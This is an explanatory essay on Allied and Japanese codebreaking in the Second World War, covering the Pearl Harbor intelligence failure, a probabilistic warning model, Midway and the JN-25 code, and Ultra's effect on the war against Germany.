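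According to these messages, the Japanese carriers practised with specially modified torpedoes from late October. An order of 4 November concerned torpedoes that two carrier divisions were to fire "against anchored capital ships". Other messages show that three of the carriers were to carry oil in drums or spare tanks, that shipyards were fitting tankers to refuel warships at sea, and that the fleet was rehearsing the procedure. The torpedo exercises suggest an attack on a fleet in harbour, and the fuel preparations suggest that the harbour was far beyond the reach of Japanese bases. This did not fit the Philippines, which were close to Japanese airfields on Formosa, so an analyst with both sets of messages would have had good reason to think of Hawaii.

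In *A New View of Pearl Harbor*, Parker blames the way the Navy used its staff. Of its 80 codebreaking officers, 53 were in Washington, 12 in Hawaii and 9 on Corregidor, with the rest in transit. Those in Washington worked mainly on diplomatic traffic, partly because the Army and Navy were competing to supply the White House with intelligence. The year before, the Navy had been able to spare only two to five people for JN-25. Parker even argues that this shortage, rather than radio silence or deception, explains why the Americans did not know where the Japanese carriers were.

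Hanyok gives the deception much more weight. The two accounts partly cover different weeks, because the most revealing messages about torpedoes and fuel date from before the fleet sailed on 26 November. Radio silence could hide the voyage but not the preparations the Japanese had already discussed by radio.

The historian David Kahn, quoted by Wilford, doubts that the messages would have helped even if the Navy had read them all, since none of them named Pearl Harbor. Some would have been obscure even after decryption. A weather report of 30 November gives the wind at "AI", and American analysts did not identify this as Oahu, the island where Pearl Harbor lies, until about 1942. Parker also knew about the attack when he chose the 72 naval messages he prints from more than 26,000. An analyst in November 1941 would have had to find them among the rest. Still, the order about anchored ships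 was unusually specific. Kimmel believed that torpedoes dropped from aircraft could not run in water as shallow as Pearl Harbor's, and Parker thinks these messages would have changed his mind.

Parker and Wohlstetter therefore describe two different failures. The men who read the message about the five harbour areas did not see what it meant, and nobody knew what the torpedo order said. In Keegan's terms, the first was a failure of interpretation and the second a failure of acquisition. More codebreakers would have given Washington the torpedo order, but would not by themselves have made anyone take the harbour message more seriously. After the Navy assigned its Hawaiian unit to JN-25 in December, progress was quick enough to make the victory at Midway possible six months later.

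### A model of when to warn

*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2016) examines whether a careful analyst could have justified a warning without the naval messages. It uses a four-part mathematical model of an analyst who must decide every half-day whether to warn or wait.

1. The crisis definition gives starting probabilities for what the enemy intends. Here these are the carriers' target, out of six, and whether their orders are immediate or delayed.
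2. The basic warning part describes how the crisis may develop. It divides the Pacific into triangles and gives the chance that the fleet moves from one to the next on the way to each target.
3. The inference part revises the probabilities of the fleet's position and target after each new signal.
4. The disutility part compares the cost of an alert with the expected cost of an attack that comes too soon for a response, and chooses when to warn.

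The revision follows Bayes' rule. The analyst multiplies the probability of each possibility by the chance of seeing the signal if that possibility were true, then rescales the results to add up to one. Here the signal was silence. If at least one of the two American listening stations was working, Blum and Paté-Cornell put the chance of hearing nothing for half a day at 0.8 for a fleet in home waters or on the open ocean, 0.5 for one close to a target such as the Philippines, and 0.2 for one near Japan's central Pacific islands, where the Americans were used to a lot of radio traffic. One silent half-day therefore multiplies the odds that the fleet is on the open ocean rather than near the Philippines by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6.

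Radio silence alone could not show whether the Japanese carriers were on the open ocean or in home waters, since it was equally likely in either case. But carriers with immediate orders for Manila would soon have been near the Philippines, where the Americans would probably have heard them. As the silence continued, two other explanations therefore became more likely. The fleet might be at home with orders to attack Manila later, or it might be on its way to Oahu. Naval intelligence settled on the first and gave too little thought to the second.

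To decide when to warn, the analyst needs the costs as well. Leaving aside the option of waiting for more evidence, an alert is worth giving when

p × L > C

where p is the chance of an attack that only an immediate alert could meet in time, L is the loss that the alert would prevent, and C is the cost of the alert. Blum and Paté-Cornell set the loss from a surprise attack on Oahu at 1 and the cost of an alert there at 0.00001, so a chance of one in 100,000 is enough. They assume that the fleet at Oahu needs two days' notice. They also assume that the Americans gained from every day's delay in the war, which gives the analyst a reason not to warn earlier than necessary.

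The table shows the starting probabilities for the carriers' target and the revised probabilities after negotiations broke down and Japan was reported to be forming two task forces.

| Target of the carriers | Before the two reports | After the two reports | Loss from a surprise attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oahu | 6.2% | 9.5% | 1 |
| Manila Bay | 55.3% | 85.5% | 0.1 |
| Kuril Islands | 14.5% | 0.1% | 0.001 |
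| Thailand | 17.6% | 1.6% | 0.0001 |
| Singapore and Kra | 2.5% | 1.2% | 0.01 |
| Borneo | 3.9% | 2.0% | 0.01 |

In the model, Manila remains a much more likely target than Oahu throughout. Even on 6 December, the estimated chance of an attack on Oahu within a week is only 2.5 per cent. Because the possible loss there is so large, the model still recommends an alert for Oahu on 2 December, when the chance of an attack in the next few days is too small to show on the graph. A leader who asked only for the most likely target would never have received that recommendation.

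Blum and Paté-Cornell acknowledge the hindsight in their analysis. They found no record of how the American chiefs weighed the burden of an alert against the harm of a missed attack, so they chose the figures themselves, justified only by their "sense of history". A July 1941 Army list of likely Japanese objectives did not include Hawaii, but they added Oahu because other reports had warned that Japan might act "unpredictably", which in at least one report clearly meant attacking the fleet in the Philippines or Hawaii. The assumption that raiders would approach Oahu in silence has a better basis, since Martin and Bellinger had made it in March.

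The model's assumed cost of an alert looks far too low. Sending the fleet to sea used fuel and interrupted training, and a commander who did so whenever the chance of attack reached one in 100,000 would rarely have the fleet in port. If an alert instead cost one per cent of the loss it might prevent, the simple rule above would still not have justified one on 5 December, when the model gave a chance of about half a per cent that the carriers would attack within four days. Blum and Paté-Cornell report that modest changes in the cost of an alert matter less than changes in the cost of a missed attack, but raising the cost of an alert to one per cent would be a thousandfold change.

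Another problem is that the model assumes the Americans heard nothing from the carriers after 26 November. If Hanyok is right that they were still plotting the carriers' call signs near Japan, a real analyst would have had to weigh false signals as well as silence, and those signals would have made an attack on Oahu look less likely. The model is therefore better as an argument for considering unlikely disasters than as proof that someone should have warned Kimmel on 2 December.

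### What a warning could have changed

A warning of even a few hours would have helped Kimmel, because crews could have manned their guns and fighters could have been in the air. Stopping the raid altogether would have been harder. Martin argued in August 1941 that a successful defence required finding the carriers before they launched their aircraft, and he lacked the long-range bombers he wanted for this.

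The Philippines offer a rough comparison with Pearl Harbor, because commanders there expected an attack. Admiral Thomas Hart had moved most of his surface ships south, partly on Washington's orders, and lost only a gunboat and two patrol aircraft on the first day. But Japanese bombers still caught many of the Army's aircraft on the ground near Manila, hours after the news from Pearl Harbor arrived. Better intelligence would probably have saved many lives and perhaps some battleships in Hawaii, but it is much harder to argue that it would have changed who won the war.

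### The claim that Roosevelt knew

Some writers claim that Roosevelt knew of the attack beforehand and let it happen to bring the United States into the war. In *Infamy* (1982), John Toland relied on Dutch officers who recalled that their codebreakers had passed on a warning. Robert Stinnett argued in *Day of Deceit* (1999) that the Navy could read the Japanese naval codes. James Rusbridger and Eric Nave, in *Betrayal at Pearl Harbor* (1991), instead accused Churchill of knowing about the attack and not telling Roosevelt.

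Most historians reject these claims. The U.S. Naval Cryptologic Veterans Association points out that the naval messages Stinnett relies on were not deciphered until 1945 and 1946. Toland also repeated the story of a sailor who said he had tracked the Japanese fleet by its radio signals. Parker suggests the sailor had heard two Soviet freighters, the Uzbekistan and the Azerbaidjan, which were crossing the North Pacific at the time.

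The supposed motive is weak too. Roosevelt had no assurance that Germany would declare war on the United States if Japan attacked. He did not need to lose the fleet either, because a Japanese attack on an alert Pearl Harbor would have started the war just as surely.

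## How codebreaking led to victory at Midway

On 4 June 1942 American dive-bombers wrecked four Japanese aircraft carriers near Midway, an atoll about 1,300 miles north-west of Hawaii. All four had taken part in the attack on Pearl Harbor. The American carriers were waiting for them because the US Navy could now read part of JN-25, the naval code it had been unable to read in 1941.

Admiral Yamamoto planned to ambush the American carriers, which had escaped the attack on Pearl Harbor, and destroy them before American shipyards could outbuild Japan. His carriers would bomb Midway and troops would land there, which would force the Pacific Fleet to come out from Hawaii to save the island. Yamamoto would be waiting farther west with his battleships.

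### Reading a quarter of the messages

Japanese clerks added a second number, called an additive, to each JN-25 code number. According to NSA's *JN-25* (2021), the additive book had 300 pages with 100 numbers on each, and clerks reused the same pages repeatedly.

That reuse was the weakness, because it let codebreakers cancel out the additive. The code number for the carrier Kaga, 01905, becomes 01884 when the additive is 00989. If another message has the code number 01200 at the same place in the additive book, it becomes 01189. Subtracting one transmitted number from the other, digit by digit and without borrowing, gives 00705, which is also the difference between the two original code numbers. By lining up many messages this way and comparing them with IBM machines, codebreakers could recover the additives. They tested their guesses with a check the Japanese had built into the system to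 help clerks catch copying errors. They then worked out what the code numbers meant, often starting from routine messages such as requests to enter port.

People could learn to recover additives quite quickly. The band of the battleship California, whose members had lost their instruments when the ship sank at Pearl Harbor, was very good at it, according to Jasper Holmes in Station HYPO's *Capt Wilford Holmes USN Interview* (2026), recorded in 1977. Holmes, a former submariner who plotted ships for Commander Rochefort's unit in Hawaii, guessed that about fifty people were working in the unit's basement by the time of Midway.

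The codebreakers still missed most of the traffic. On 26 May Admiral Chester Nimitz, commander of the Pacific Fleet, told Admiral Ernest King, commander-in-chief of the US Fleet, that his stations copied only 60 per cent of possible messages and decoded 40 per cent of those (quoted in Parker 1993, *A Priceless Advantage*). They were therefore decoding about a quarter of the total.

A quarter was enough, probably because the operation was so large. Yamamoto was assembling more than 200 ships, whose crews needed charts, supplies and instructions. One ship asked for charts of Hawaiian and Alaskan waters, and another message gave an air unit's next address as "AF". The stations in Hawaii, Washington and Melbourne, where the codebreakers from Corregidor had moved, often intercepted the same message with different gaps and could combine their copies. By 8 May Rochefort's unit had correctly identified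 a new striking force of four carriers, with battleships and cruisers, under Vice-Admiral Chuichi Nagumo.

### The dispute over AF

The Japanese called their target AF, and the Americans had to work out where it was. They knew that Japanese place codes beginning with A stood for American territory, and that AH was Oahu. The codebreakers on Corregidor identified AF as Midway in March, and those in Melbourne and Hawaii agreed.

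OP-20-G, the Navy's codebreaking office in Washington, thought AF was a communications label, not a place. In mid-May some people in Washington suggested that AF meant Samoa, the American west coast or Hawaii itself. A message of 15 May, apparently written by Admiral Richmond Turner, the head of War Plans, predicted that the force leaving Japan would attack north-eastern Australia, New Caledonia and Fiji. A few days later Turner overruled the codebreakers on a narrower point, the role of the Japanese northern commander. The codebreakers were "to assume that Admiral Turner's views are correct" unless the files proved otherwise.

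Holmes, who had learned about Midway's water supply while at the University of Hawaii, suggested a way to settle the argument about AF. Nimitz's headquarters told the garrison by undersea cable, which the Japanese could not overhear, to report by radio in plain English that its distillation plant had broken down. The Japanese intercepted the report and passed it to Tokyo. On 22 May Melbourne published a translation of their message that the air unit at AF had "only enough water for two weeks".

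Parker at first doubted the story because he could find no trace of the order in Nimitz's files. Then Donald Showers, who had been a young ensign at the desk next to Holmes's, wrote to Parker with an eyewitness account. In *Revisiting the Dispute over the Identification of "AF" as Midway*, Parker prints the account and withdraws his doubt.

The water trick probably mattered less than its fame suggests. On 14 May Nimitz was warning of an attack on Hawaii or the west coast, and two days later he told King that he expected a landing at Midway. Schorreck's *The Role of COMINT in the Battle of Midway* considers whether the trick explains this change, but the Japanese report refers to messages of 19 and 20 May. By then Nimitz had already ordered his carriers home from the South Pacific, and King agreed with him about Midway. The trick did end the argument among the analysts in Washington.

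### Layton's forecast and Nimitz's decision

General Delos Emmons, the Army commander in Hawaii, thought Nimitz should defend Oahu. On 25 May he warned Nimitz against relying on reports of Japanese intentions and advised him to plan for what the Japanese could do. That is good advice for a commander with enough ships to cover every target, but Nimitz had three carriers, one of them damaged. He was more like the defender with one division and two ports, for whom information is worth most. Nimitz had Captain James Steele argue the opposing case at every opportunity, but Steele never gave him enough reason to change his mind.

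A decrypt published on 18 May revealed that the Japanese carriers would attack from the north-west and launch their aircraft about 50 miles from AF. Nimitz sent a submarine to patrol that spot the same day. On 25 May Rochefort's unit solved the separate cipher that the Japanese used for dates and learned that they planned to attack the Aleutian Islands, off Alaska, on 3 June and Midway on 4 June. Schorreck notes that the sailing dates of Japanese ships had already pointed to about 4 June. On 27 May the Japanese changed the main cipher, and almost all new messages became unreadable. Rochefort's unit kept following the fleet by traffic analysis and correctly matched five destroyer squadrons to the forces they were escorting.

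Nimitz wanted a more exact forecast from his intelligence officer, Edwin Layton. Munson (2016), in *The Battle of Midway*, quotes the answer from Layton's memoirs. The carriers would probably attack on the morning of 4 June from a bearing of 325 degrees, roughly north-west, and search planes could sight them about 175 miles from Midway at around 7 a.m. When the first sightings came in, Nimitz told Layton he was only "five minutes, five degrees, and five miles out". In *H-006-1*, the Navy historian Cox (2017) gives the predicted time as 6 a.m., which fits better because a search plane reported the carriers at 6.04. Cox thinks the error in position was a little larger than Nimitz said.

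No single message contained all of this. Layton combined decrypts with other intelligence, allowed for the weather, and drew on what he had learned about Japanese thinking while studying the language in Japan for years. His forecast therefore depended on better judgment as well as better facts.

Nimitz committed all three carriers. Enterprise and Hornet reached Pearl Harbor on 26 May. Yorktown, damaged in the Battle of the Coral Sea earlier that month, arrived the next day and sailed again on 30 May after hurried repairs. The carriers waited north-east of Midway. Nimitz also filled the island with aircraft and stationed submarines around it.

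His confidence came partly from a mistake. Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-Gram 006* (2017) points out that he overrated American tactical skill, as did almost everyone in the US Navy, because they did not regard Pearl Harbor as a fair fight.

Nimitz also used the decrypts to keep his own movements secret. The Japanese planned to send seaplanes over Oahu, refuelling them from a submarine at a remote reef called French Frigate Shoals. Nimitz had ships patrol the reef, and the submarine's captain found one anchored in the lagoon and had to abandon the refuelling. Two other American ships sailed around the Coral Sea exchanging radio traffic like that of a carrier force. Japanese analysts reported to Yamamoto that American carriers were still there.

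On 27 May, a diarist at Nimitz's headquarters admitted that the Japanese might be "pulling our leg and using radio deception on a grand scale", a reasonable fear after Pearl Harbor. Nimitz accepted the codebreakers' intelligence, but Admiral Robert Theobald, who commanded the force defending Alaska, did not. Theobald had accurate reports from the same codebreakers of the Japanese plan for the Aleutians. He decided that they were a ruse and placed his main force 400 miles south of his base at Kodiak. The Japanese bombed Dutch Harbor and occupied the islands of Attu and Kiska.

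### The forces that met

Yamamoto had far more ships than Nimitz, but he had spread them across the North Pacific. Some were attacking the Aleutians, others were escorting the landing force, and his own battleships were several hundred miles behind the carriers. He feared the Americans would refuse to fight if they saw how strong he was. The table combines the totals in *The Battles for Midway and the Aleutians* with Cox's count of the forces near Midway on 4 June.

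| | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers in the Midway and Aleutian operations | 8 | 3 |
| Battleships in the two operations | 11 | 0 |
| Carriers in the battle of 4 June | 4 | 3 |
| Escorts with those carriers | 20 | 25 |
| Aircraft on the carriers | 248 | 233 |
| Aircraft based on Midway | 0 | 127 |

The Americans therefore had 360 aircraft against Japan's 248 where the battle was fought. Parker's figures differ slightly but also give the Americans more aircraft. Cox finds the two sides about equal in dive-bombers, which did nearly all the damage.

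Codebreaking showed Nimitz which part of Yamamoto's divided fleet to attack, though it had not caused Yamamoto to divide it. It had also helped reduce the number of carriers Japan could send to Midway. In late April, decrypts led Nimitz to send two carriers to the Coral Sea. The battle there damaged the Japanese carrier Shokaku and left her sister ship Zuikaku without most of her aircraft, so neither could go to Midway.

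The Japanese could have discovered the danger without reading any American messages. In a war game before the operation, the officer playing the American side did what Nimitz later did, with results close to those of the real battle. The umpire ruled the move impossible and restored the sunken Japanese carriers. In the operations order that followed, the Japanese wrote that "the enemy lacks the will to fight".

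The Japanese had some warning at sea too. Holmes had been writing dummy messages, disguised as reports on thermodynamics, to keep the number of urgent American signals steady. But Japanese analysts noticed that 72 of 180 messages from Pearl Harbor were urgent, and suspected that an American force had sailed. Parker says Yamamoto did not pass this on to Nagumo, either because he wanted to keep radio silence or because he assumed Nagumo had heard it from Tokyo. Munson reports a newer view from the historians Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully that Nagumo did receive intelligence from Tokyo on the way but failed to adjust.

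### What happened on 4 June

The decrypts had told Nimitz where and when the Japanese would attack, giving him a chance to surprise them. His pilots still had to find and hit the carriers, and for most of the morning they failed.

Nagumo sent 108 aircraft to bomb Midway soon after dawn and kept 107 in reserve, armed to attack ships. When the first attack proved insufficient, he ordered crews to rearm the reserve for a second attack on the island. He did not yet know that American carriers were nearby. Aircraft from Midway then attacked his ships repeatedly but scored no hits.

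Enterprise and Hornet launched 117 aircraft, and Yorktown sent more later, but the Americans could not coordinate the attacks. The three carriers' torpedo squadrons arrived separately. Only six of their 41 aircraft returned to the carriers, and none of their torpedoes hit. Hornet's torpedo squadron lost all fifteen aircraft and all but one of its thirty men, while the rest of Hornet's air group did not find the Japanese fleet.

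The torpedo attacks did help by forcing the Japanese carriers to keep manoeuvring and landing and launching fighters, so they could not bring their own strike aircraft up on deck. In older accounts, the Japanese were five minutes from launching their strike when the dive-bombers appeared, but Cox says they needed at least another 45 minutes.

Two dive-bomber squadrons from Enterprise found the carriers by following a Japanese destroyer that was hurrying to rejoin the fleet after staying behind to attack the American submarine Nautilus. A squadron from Yorktown, which had taken off more than an hour later, arrived at the same moment by coincidence. Together they crippled Akagi, Kaga and Soryu. The fourth carrier, Hiryu, launched two small strikes that left Yorktown sinking, and American dive-bombers crippled Hiryu that afternoon.

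Although Jacobsen (2013) was a navy cryptologist, his *Navy Cryptology and the Battle of Midway* gives luck much of the credit for the Americans finding the carriers. Some of this luck depended on earlier decisions. Nautilus was in the area because Nimitz had used the decrypts to decide to station submarines off Midway. But the Enterprise pilots could not have learned from any decrypt that they should follow that destroyer. If they had missed the fleet as Hornet's did, a single squadron would have faced four carriers. Cox thinks that if Akagi had survived the one bomb that hit her, she alone might have taken out all three American carriers.

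American intelligence also missed Yamamoto's own force. King had mentioned on 17 May that battleships might take up a position west of Midway, but on 21 May the Melbourne unit concluded from radio activity that Yamamoto would not go to sea. Rochefort's unit located him by radio direction finding on 6 June, after the Japanese carriers had sunk. The mistake did little harm because his guns were out of range, though it could have been serious if the Americans had chased the retreating Japanese much farther west.

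### Whether Midway decided the war

Codebreaking was probably decisive for the battle. Without it, the American carriers might well have been in the South Pacific when Nagumo attacked. Nimitz said that if the Japanese had caught his carriers dispersed, the battle "would have ended far differently". It is less clear that Japan would have captured the island. According to HistoryNet's review, *Shattered Sword* (2005), Parshall and Tully's history of the Japanese side, finds that the landing had poor prospects even if the Japanese had won at sea.

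The case that Midway decided the whole war is much weaker, because of American shipbuilding. The United States had 11 carriers under construction on the day of Pearl Harbor. By one estimate, even after a catastrophic defeat at Midway, it would have matched Japan in carriers by about September 1943 and had nearly twice Japan's carrier aircraft capacity by mid-1944. The Americans slowed their carrier programme in late 1944 because they no longer needed so many. An economic analysis quoted in Borepatch's *Two views of Pacific Theater in World* (2013) concludes that in macroeconomic terms the battle "was really a non-event".

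Japan could not replace its losses in the same way. Only one new Japanese fleet carrier reached a major fleet action during the rest of the war, and an American submarine sank it there. Most of Japan's experienced pilots survived Midway, contrary to many older accounts, and died later in the fighting around the Solomon Islands.

Cox disputes the shipbuilding argument on political grounds, saying that after a defeat Roosevelt would have found it very hard to keep giving priority to the war against Germany. Germany might then have had time to build an atomic bomb, or the Soviet Union to overrun western Europe. The political effect is plausible, but the later outcomes depend on so many other decisions that we can learn little from them about what Midway changed.

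A better objection is that Yamamoto hoped to win quickly so that Japan could negotiate a peace that left it with its gains. Japan was not trying to conquer the United States, so the number of American ships due in 1944 would have mattered only if Americans were still willing to fight. A defeat at Midway would have tested that willingness. After Pearl Harbor, it seems unlikely that Americans would have accepted such a peace. If so, the victory made the Pacific war shorter and less destructive but did not determine who won it.

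### The newspaper leak

On 7 June the *Chicago Tribune* reported that the Navy had known of the Japanese plan in advance, including that the attack on Dutch Harbor was a feint. The story named the Japanese carriers and many of their escorts. Investigators found that it was almost word for word the same as an estimate of the Japanese fleet that Nimitz had sent to his commanders on 31 May.

The reporter, Stanley Johnston, had survived the sinking of the carrier Lexington in the Coral Sea and was travelling home with her crew on a transport ship. Nimitz had needed to get the intelligence to his commanders quickly, and his message had gone out in a system that nearly every ship could read, so it also reached many people who had no use for it. Officers from Lexington decoded it on the transport, although it was not addressed to them, and Johnston saw a copy.

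The *Tribune* did not mention codebreaking. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the gossip columnist Walter Winchell came much closer to revealing it. On 5 July he told his radio audience that "intercepted messages" had twice changed the fate of the civilised world, and two days later he wrote that the *Tribune* had allegedly revealed the decoding of Japanese messages.

King was furious, and the government took the case to a grand jury in Chicago. But a trial might have confirmed to the Japanese that the Navy had broken their code. In August the British, who feared for their own codebreaking, wrote to King that protecting the source mattered more than almost anything else. He assured them that the Navy would do nothing to make the damage worse, and within days the *Tribune* announced that the jury had cleared it.

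The Japanese changed JN-25 again on 15 August, only about two months after the previous change, and the Americans needed nearly four months to read it again. OP-20-G blamed the leak for the change. Parker says nobody knows whether the Japanese ever noticed the story. The timing is weak evidence that the leak caused the change, since the Japanese had also replaced the additive book twice in the second half of 1941, when there had been no leak. If the Japanese had known that the Americans were reading the code, they would probably have abandoned it altogether.

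The codebreaking remained secret after the war. Samuel Eliot Morison, who wrote the Navy's operational history, eventually learned about it but could not write about it. His 1949 account of Midway attributes Nimitz's knowledge to "various bits of information from a variety of sources". The public began to learn about the codebreaking in 1967, from Walter Lord's book *Incredible Victory*.

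## Ultra and the war against Germany

At Midway, codebreaking helped to win one battle within a few weeks. Against Germany and Italy, the Allies had Ultra in quantity from the summer of 1941 until the war in Europe ended in May 1945. Its effects built up over four years, so they are much harder to measure than those of codebreaking at Midway. Hinsley, the official historian, once said that Ultra had shortened the war by two to four years. John Ferris, who wrote the authorised history of GCHQ, Bletchley's successor, thinks it shortened the war by several months.

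### Reading Enigma and Fish

Enigma was a cipher machine about the size of a typewriter. Each keystroke sent a current through three wheels with scrambled wiring. A reflector then sent it back through the wheels by another path, and a lamp lit up to show the enciphered letter. The wheels turned as the operator typed, so the same letter came out differently each time. Military versions also swapped letters on a plugboard.

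An operator who chose three wheels from a set of five could arrange them in 60 ways, each with 26 × 26 × 26 starting positions, for a total of more than a million settings before counting the plugboard. *Der Einfluss der alliierten Funkaufklärung auf den Verlauf des Zweiten Weltkrieges* (Rohwer, 1979) describes a weakness created by the reflector, which let the receiver decipher a message with the sender's setting but also meant that no letter could be enciphered as itself.

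Enigma never enciphered a letter as itself, which helped codebreakers who had a crib, a guess at some of the words in a message. They slid the crib along the enciphered text and rejected every position where the same letter appeared in both. With a crib of 20 letters, this test ruled out slightly more than half of the wrong positions on average. A machine called a bombe then searched for wheel settings that could have turned the crib into the enciphered text. German habits supplied many of the cribs. According to Ratcliff's *Delusions of Intelligence*, different services sometimes had to repeat a message word for word in several ciphers, so once the British had read one version they could use it to attack the others.

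Polish codebreakers worked out the wiring of the Enigma machine's wheels in the 1930s, with help from documents a spy supplied, and built the first bombes. They gave their methods to Britain and France when a German attack threatened. The British bombe, which Alan Turing and his colleagues developed, was about fifteen times more powerful than the Polish one.

Even with this machine, Bletchley could not break the naval cipher without captured material. *Hinsley, Francis Harry, 1918-1998* (Langhorne, 2017) recounts that Hinsley, then a student recruit, guessed that German trawlers off Iceland were carrying Enigma equipment. The British captured two of the trawlers in May and June 1941, and took more material from the submarine U-110. After that, Bletchley could read the naval traffic.

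The Germans ran as many as fifty separate Enigma networks at once, each with its own settings, called a key, which changed every midnight. Bletchley grew from about 120 staff in 1939 to 7,000 in early 1944, but it never had enough bombes for every key. It often solved the most important ones by breakfast, and could then read the rest of that day's messages as soon as they arrived.

The Germans increasingly used teleprinter ciphers, which the British called Fish, for messages between Berlin and its senior commanders. Fish was more complex than Enigma, but mathematicians worked out the cipher machine's design from careless German test transmissions, and Bletchley built Colossus, the first operational electronic computer, to help read the traffic. Hinsley recalled in a 1993 talk at Cambridge that Fish messages usually took about a week to read. The delay did little harm because the messages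 contained long-term plans and assessments.

Delay mattered much more with Enigma because its messages often concerned the same day or the next. In the spring of 1942 the British had a month's notice that General Erwin Rommel, the German commander in North Africa, would attack near the end of May. But they knew nothing of his plan, and when the battle of Gazala began they were reading his army's messages at least a week late. Rommel won the battle. From early June the average delay fell to 24 hours.

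Coverage was also uneven. Ratcliff reports that in March 1944 Bletchley solved the keys for 62 per cent of the German air force messages it worked on, but only 30 per cent of the army's. The Italian armed forces mostly relied on old-fashioned codebooks, and after they introduced new ones in 1940, the British could not read any messages encoded with them.

### Greece and Crete

From January 1941, decrypts confirmed that Germany was preparing to attack Greece. Hinsley thought the decrypts might have shown the British that no force they could spare from the Middle East would stop the attack. The British sent troops anyway, and the decrypts helped them retreat in good order. The intelligence would have been more useful before the troops left Egypt, when the government could still have decided not to send them.

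In May the Germans attacked Crete from the air. Bletchley had given the defenders full details of the plan in good time. The defenders inflicted extremely heavy losses but lost the island. Many at Bletchley felt that commanders had misused their work for the first time in the war. Hinsley later suspected that this was unfair. If he was right, the defenders lost because they were too weak to hold Crete even with good intelligence.

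### Rommel's supply ships

Rommel's fuel, ammunition and replacement tanks had to cross the Mediterranean. At the end of June 1941, Bletchley broke an Italian machine cipher used for messages about this shipping. British submarines and aircraft, many of them operating from Malta, could then look for particular ships. The losses stopped Rommel from advancing further before the British attacked in November. During that offensive, losses rose to half of the ships that sailed.

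Germany responded by sending more aircraft and submarines to the Mediterranean, and by the end of the year they had neutralised Malta. Bletchley still read the shipping messages, but the British could no longer act on much of what they learned. In January 1942 Rommel attacked again.

Ultra probably mattered most in North Africa in the summer of 1942, after Rommel won at Gazala and advanced into Egypt. His army had asked for maps of the main Egyptian cities. General Claude Auchinleck, the British commander, said that without Ultra "Rommel would certainly have got through to Cairo". Hinsley's study of how the British used the decrypts in June and July supports this view. Auchinleck was judging his own campaign, but he had little reason to give the codebreakers credit he could have claimed himself.

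In August the British knew Rommel's exact plan for his next attack, at Alam Halfa, but they did not defeat him in the field. He gave up after two days because he was short of fuel. The British had sunk 41 per cent of the fuel shipped to him in the second half of the month.

By the time the British attacked at El Alamein on 23 October, they had about five times as many tanks and aircraft as Rommel. Hinsley thinks this superiority influenced the battle more than Ultra did, although Ultra had helped to produce it by guiding attacks on Rommel's supplies. With such an advantage, the British commander no longer needed to know exactly what Rommel would do. He still had a continuous stream of decrypts after the battle, but he failed to cut off Rommel's retreat.

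The British had to hide the source of these successes. Before attacking a ship, they sent an aircraft or submarine to "find" it and report the sighting by radio, so that the enemy would overhear. Hinsley said the Germans and Italians concluded that Britain had 400 submarines in the Mediterranean, when it had 25. This precaution also limited how many ships the British could attack, because commanders might know about seventeen ships but have time to stage sightings of only a few.

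### Convoys and submarines

Britain depended on food, fuel and weapons that came across the Atlantic in convoys. Admiral Karl Dönitz directed the German submarines, or U-boats, by radio, and placed them in lines across the routes he expected convoys to take. Once Bletchley could read his orders, the Admiralty could send the convoys around the lines.

U-boats sank an average of 282,000 tons of shipping a month from March to June 1941. From July to December the average fell to 120,000 tons, with only 62,000 sunk in November. Hinsley cites a calculation that Ultra saved about 1.5 million tons, or 350 ships, in those last six months. That is 250,000 tons a month, which implies that U-boats would have sunk about 370,000 tons a month without Ultra. This is plausible because the average number of U-boats at sea in the Atlantic doubled from about 18 in April to about 36 in August, according to *Start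 of Wolf Packs*, a chapter of an American study of anti-submarine warfare. In his 1993 talk, however, Hinsley credited the same saving to the last four months of the year alone, which would imply considerably higher losses without Ultra.

He was probably also wrong to attribute this victory entirely to Ultra. The American study describes other difficulties for the Germans. British escorts had been so successful in March that U-boats gave up attacking convoys at close range on the surface, and experienced U-boat commanders were scarce. Escorts also began to accompany convoys for the whole crossing. In the autumn Germany moved 21 U-boats to the Mediterranean, although that was partly because Ultra had helped the British sink so many supply ships there.

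In February 1942 the Atlantic U-boats began using an Enigma with a fourth wheel, and Bletchley could not read their messages again until December. The loss of Ultra mattered less for the first few months, because most of the U-boats were hunting unescorted ships off the American coast, where there were no convoys to redirect. But when the U-boats returned to the convoy routes in the autumn, sinkings rose sharply. Bletchley's break back into the cipher in December brought sinkings down again until the end of February.

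Then rerouting stopped working, even though Bletchley was still reading the messages, because there were too many U-boats to avoid. The average number in the area had risen from 35 in December to 70 in March. The table gives the results in the North Atlantic from Behrens (1954), in *Effects on U-Boat Performance of Intelligence from Decryption of Allied Communication*.

| Month in 1943 | Ships sunk by U-boats | U-boats sunk | Ships sunk per U-boat lost |
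|---|---|---|---|
| February | 36 | 10 | 3.6 |
| March | 48 | 6 | 8.0 |
| April | 20 | 10 | 2.0 |
| May | 19 | 34 | 0.56 |

The change in April and May came because the Allies fought the U-boats instead of avoiding them. They now had aircraft that could cover the middle of the ocean, better radar, radio direction finders on escort ships, and groups of warships with small aircraft carriers, and their scientists were advising them on convoy size and tactics. Dönitz withdrew his U-boats from the North Atlantic in May. Ultra helped the new forces find their targets, but Hinsley considers it only one of several causes of the change, whereas he considers it the sole cause of the earlier successful rerouting.

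### What the Germans read

German codebreakers had successes of their own. From January to June 1942 they read the cipher of the American military attaché in Cairo, who was reporting on the British army that Rommel was fighting. They also read the Allied convoy cipher, with slight success in late 1942 and much more in the first five months of 1943.

Behrens, who worked for the US Navy's operations analysts, used Dönitz's captured war diary to measure the effect of German codebreaking. For each convoy, he noted whether the diary mentioned decrypted information about it and whether the U-boats found it. He estimated that codebreaking had doubled the rate at which they found convoys and had probably led to the loss of more than 60 additional Allied ships. This is better evidence than most estimates of this kind because it rests on many similar convoys in the same ocean. However, Dönitz may have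 had information about other convoys that he chose not to pursue, and the diary would not mention these.

The Allies replaced the convoy cipher in June 1943, after decrypted German messages showed that it was insecure, and the Germans got little of use from the new one. The historian Dermot Turing argues in History of War's *What if the Allies Hadn't Cracked the Enigma Code?* that without Ultra the British would have stayed complacent about their own codes, and Germany might have kept its intelligence advantage for much longer. Hinsley's counterfactual leaves out this benefit of Ultra.

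Turing overstates the new cipher's importance when he doubts that the turning point in the Atlantic would have come without it. Dönitz had already withdrawn his U-boats in May. The new cipher more likely contributed to their failure when they returned in September.

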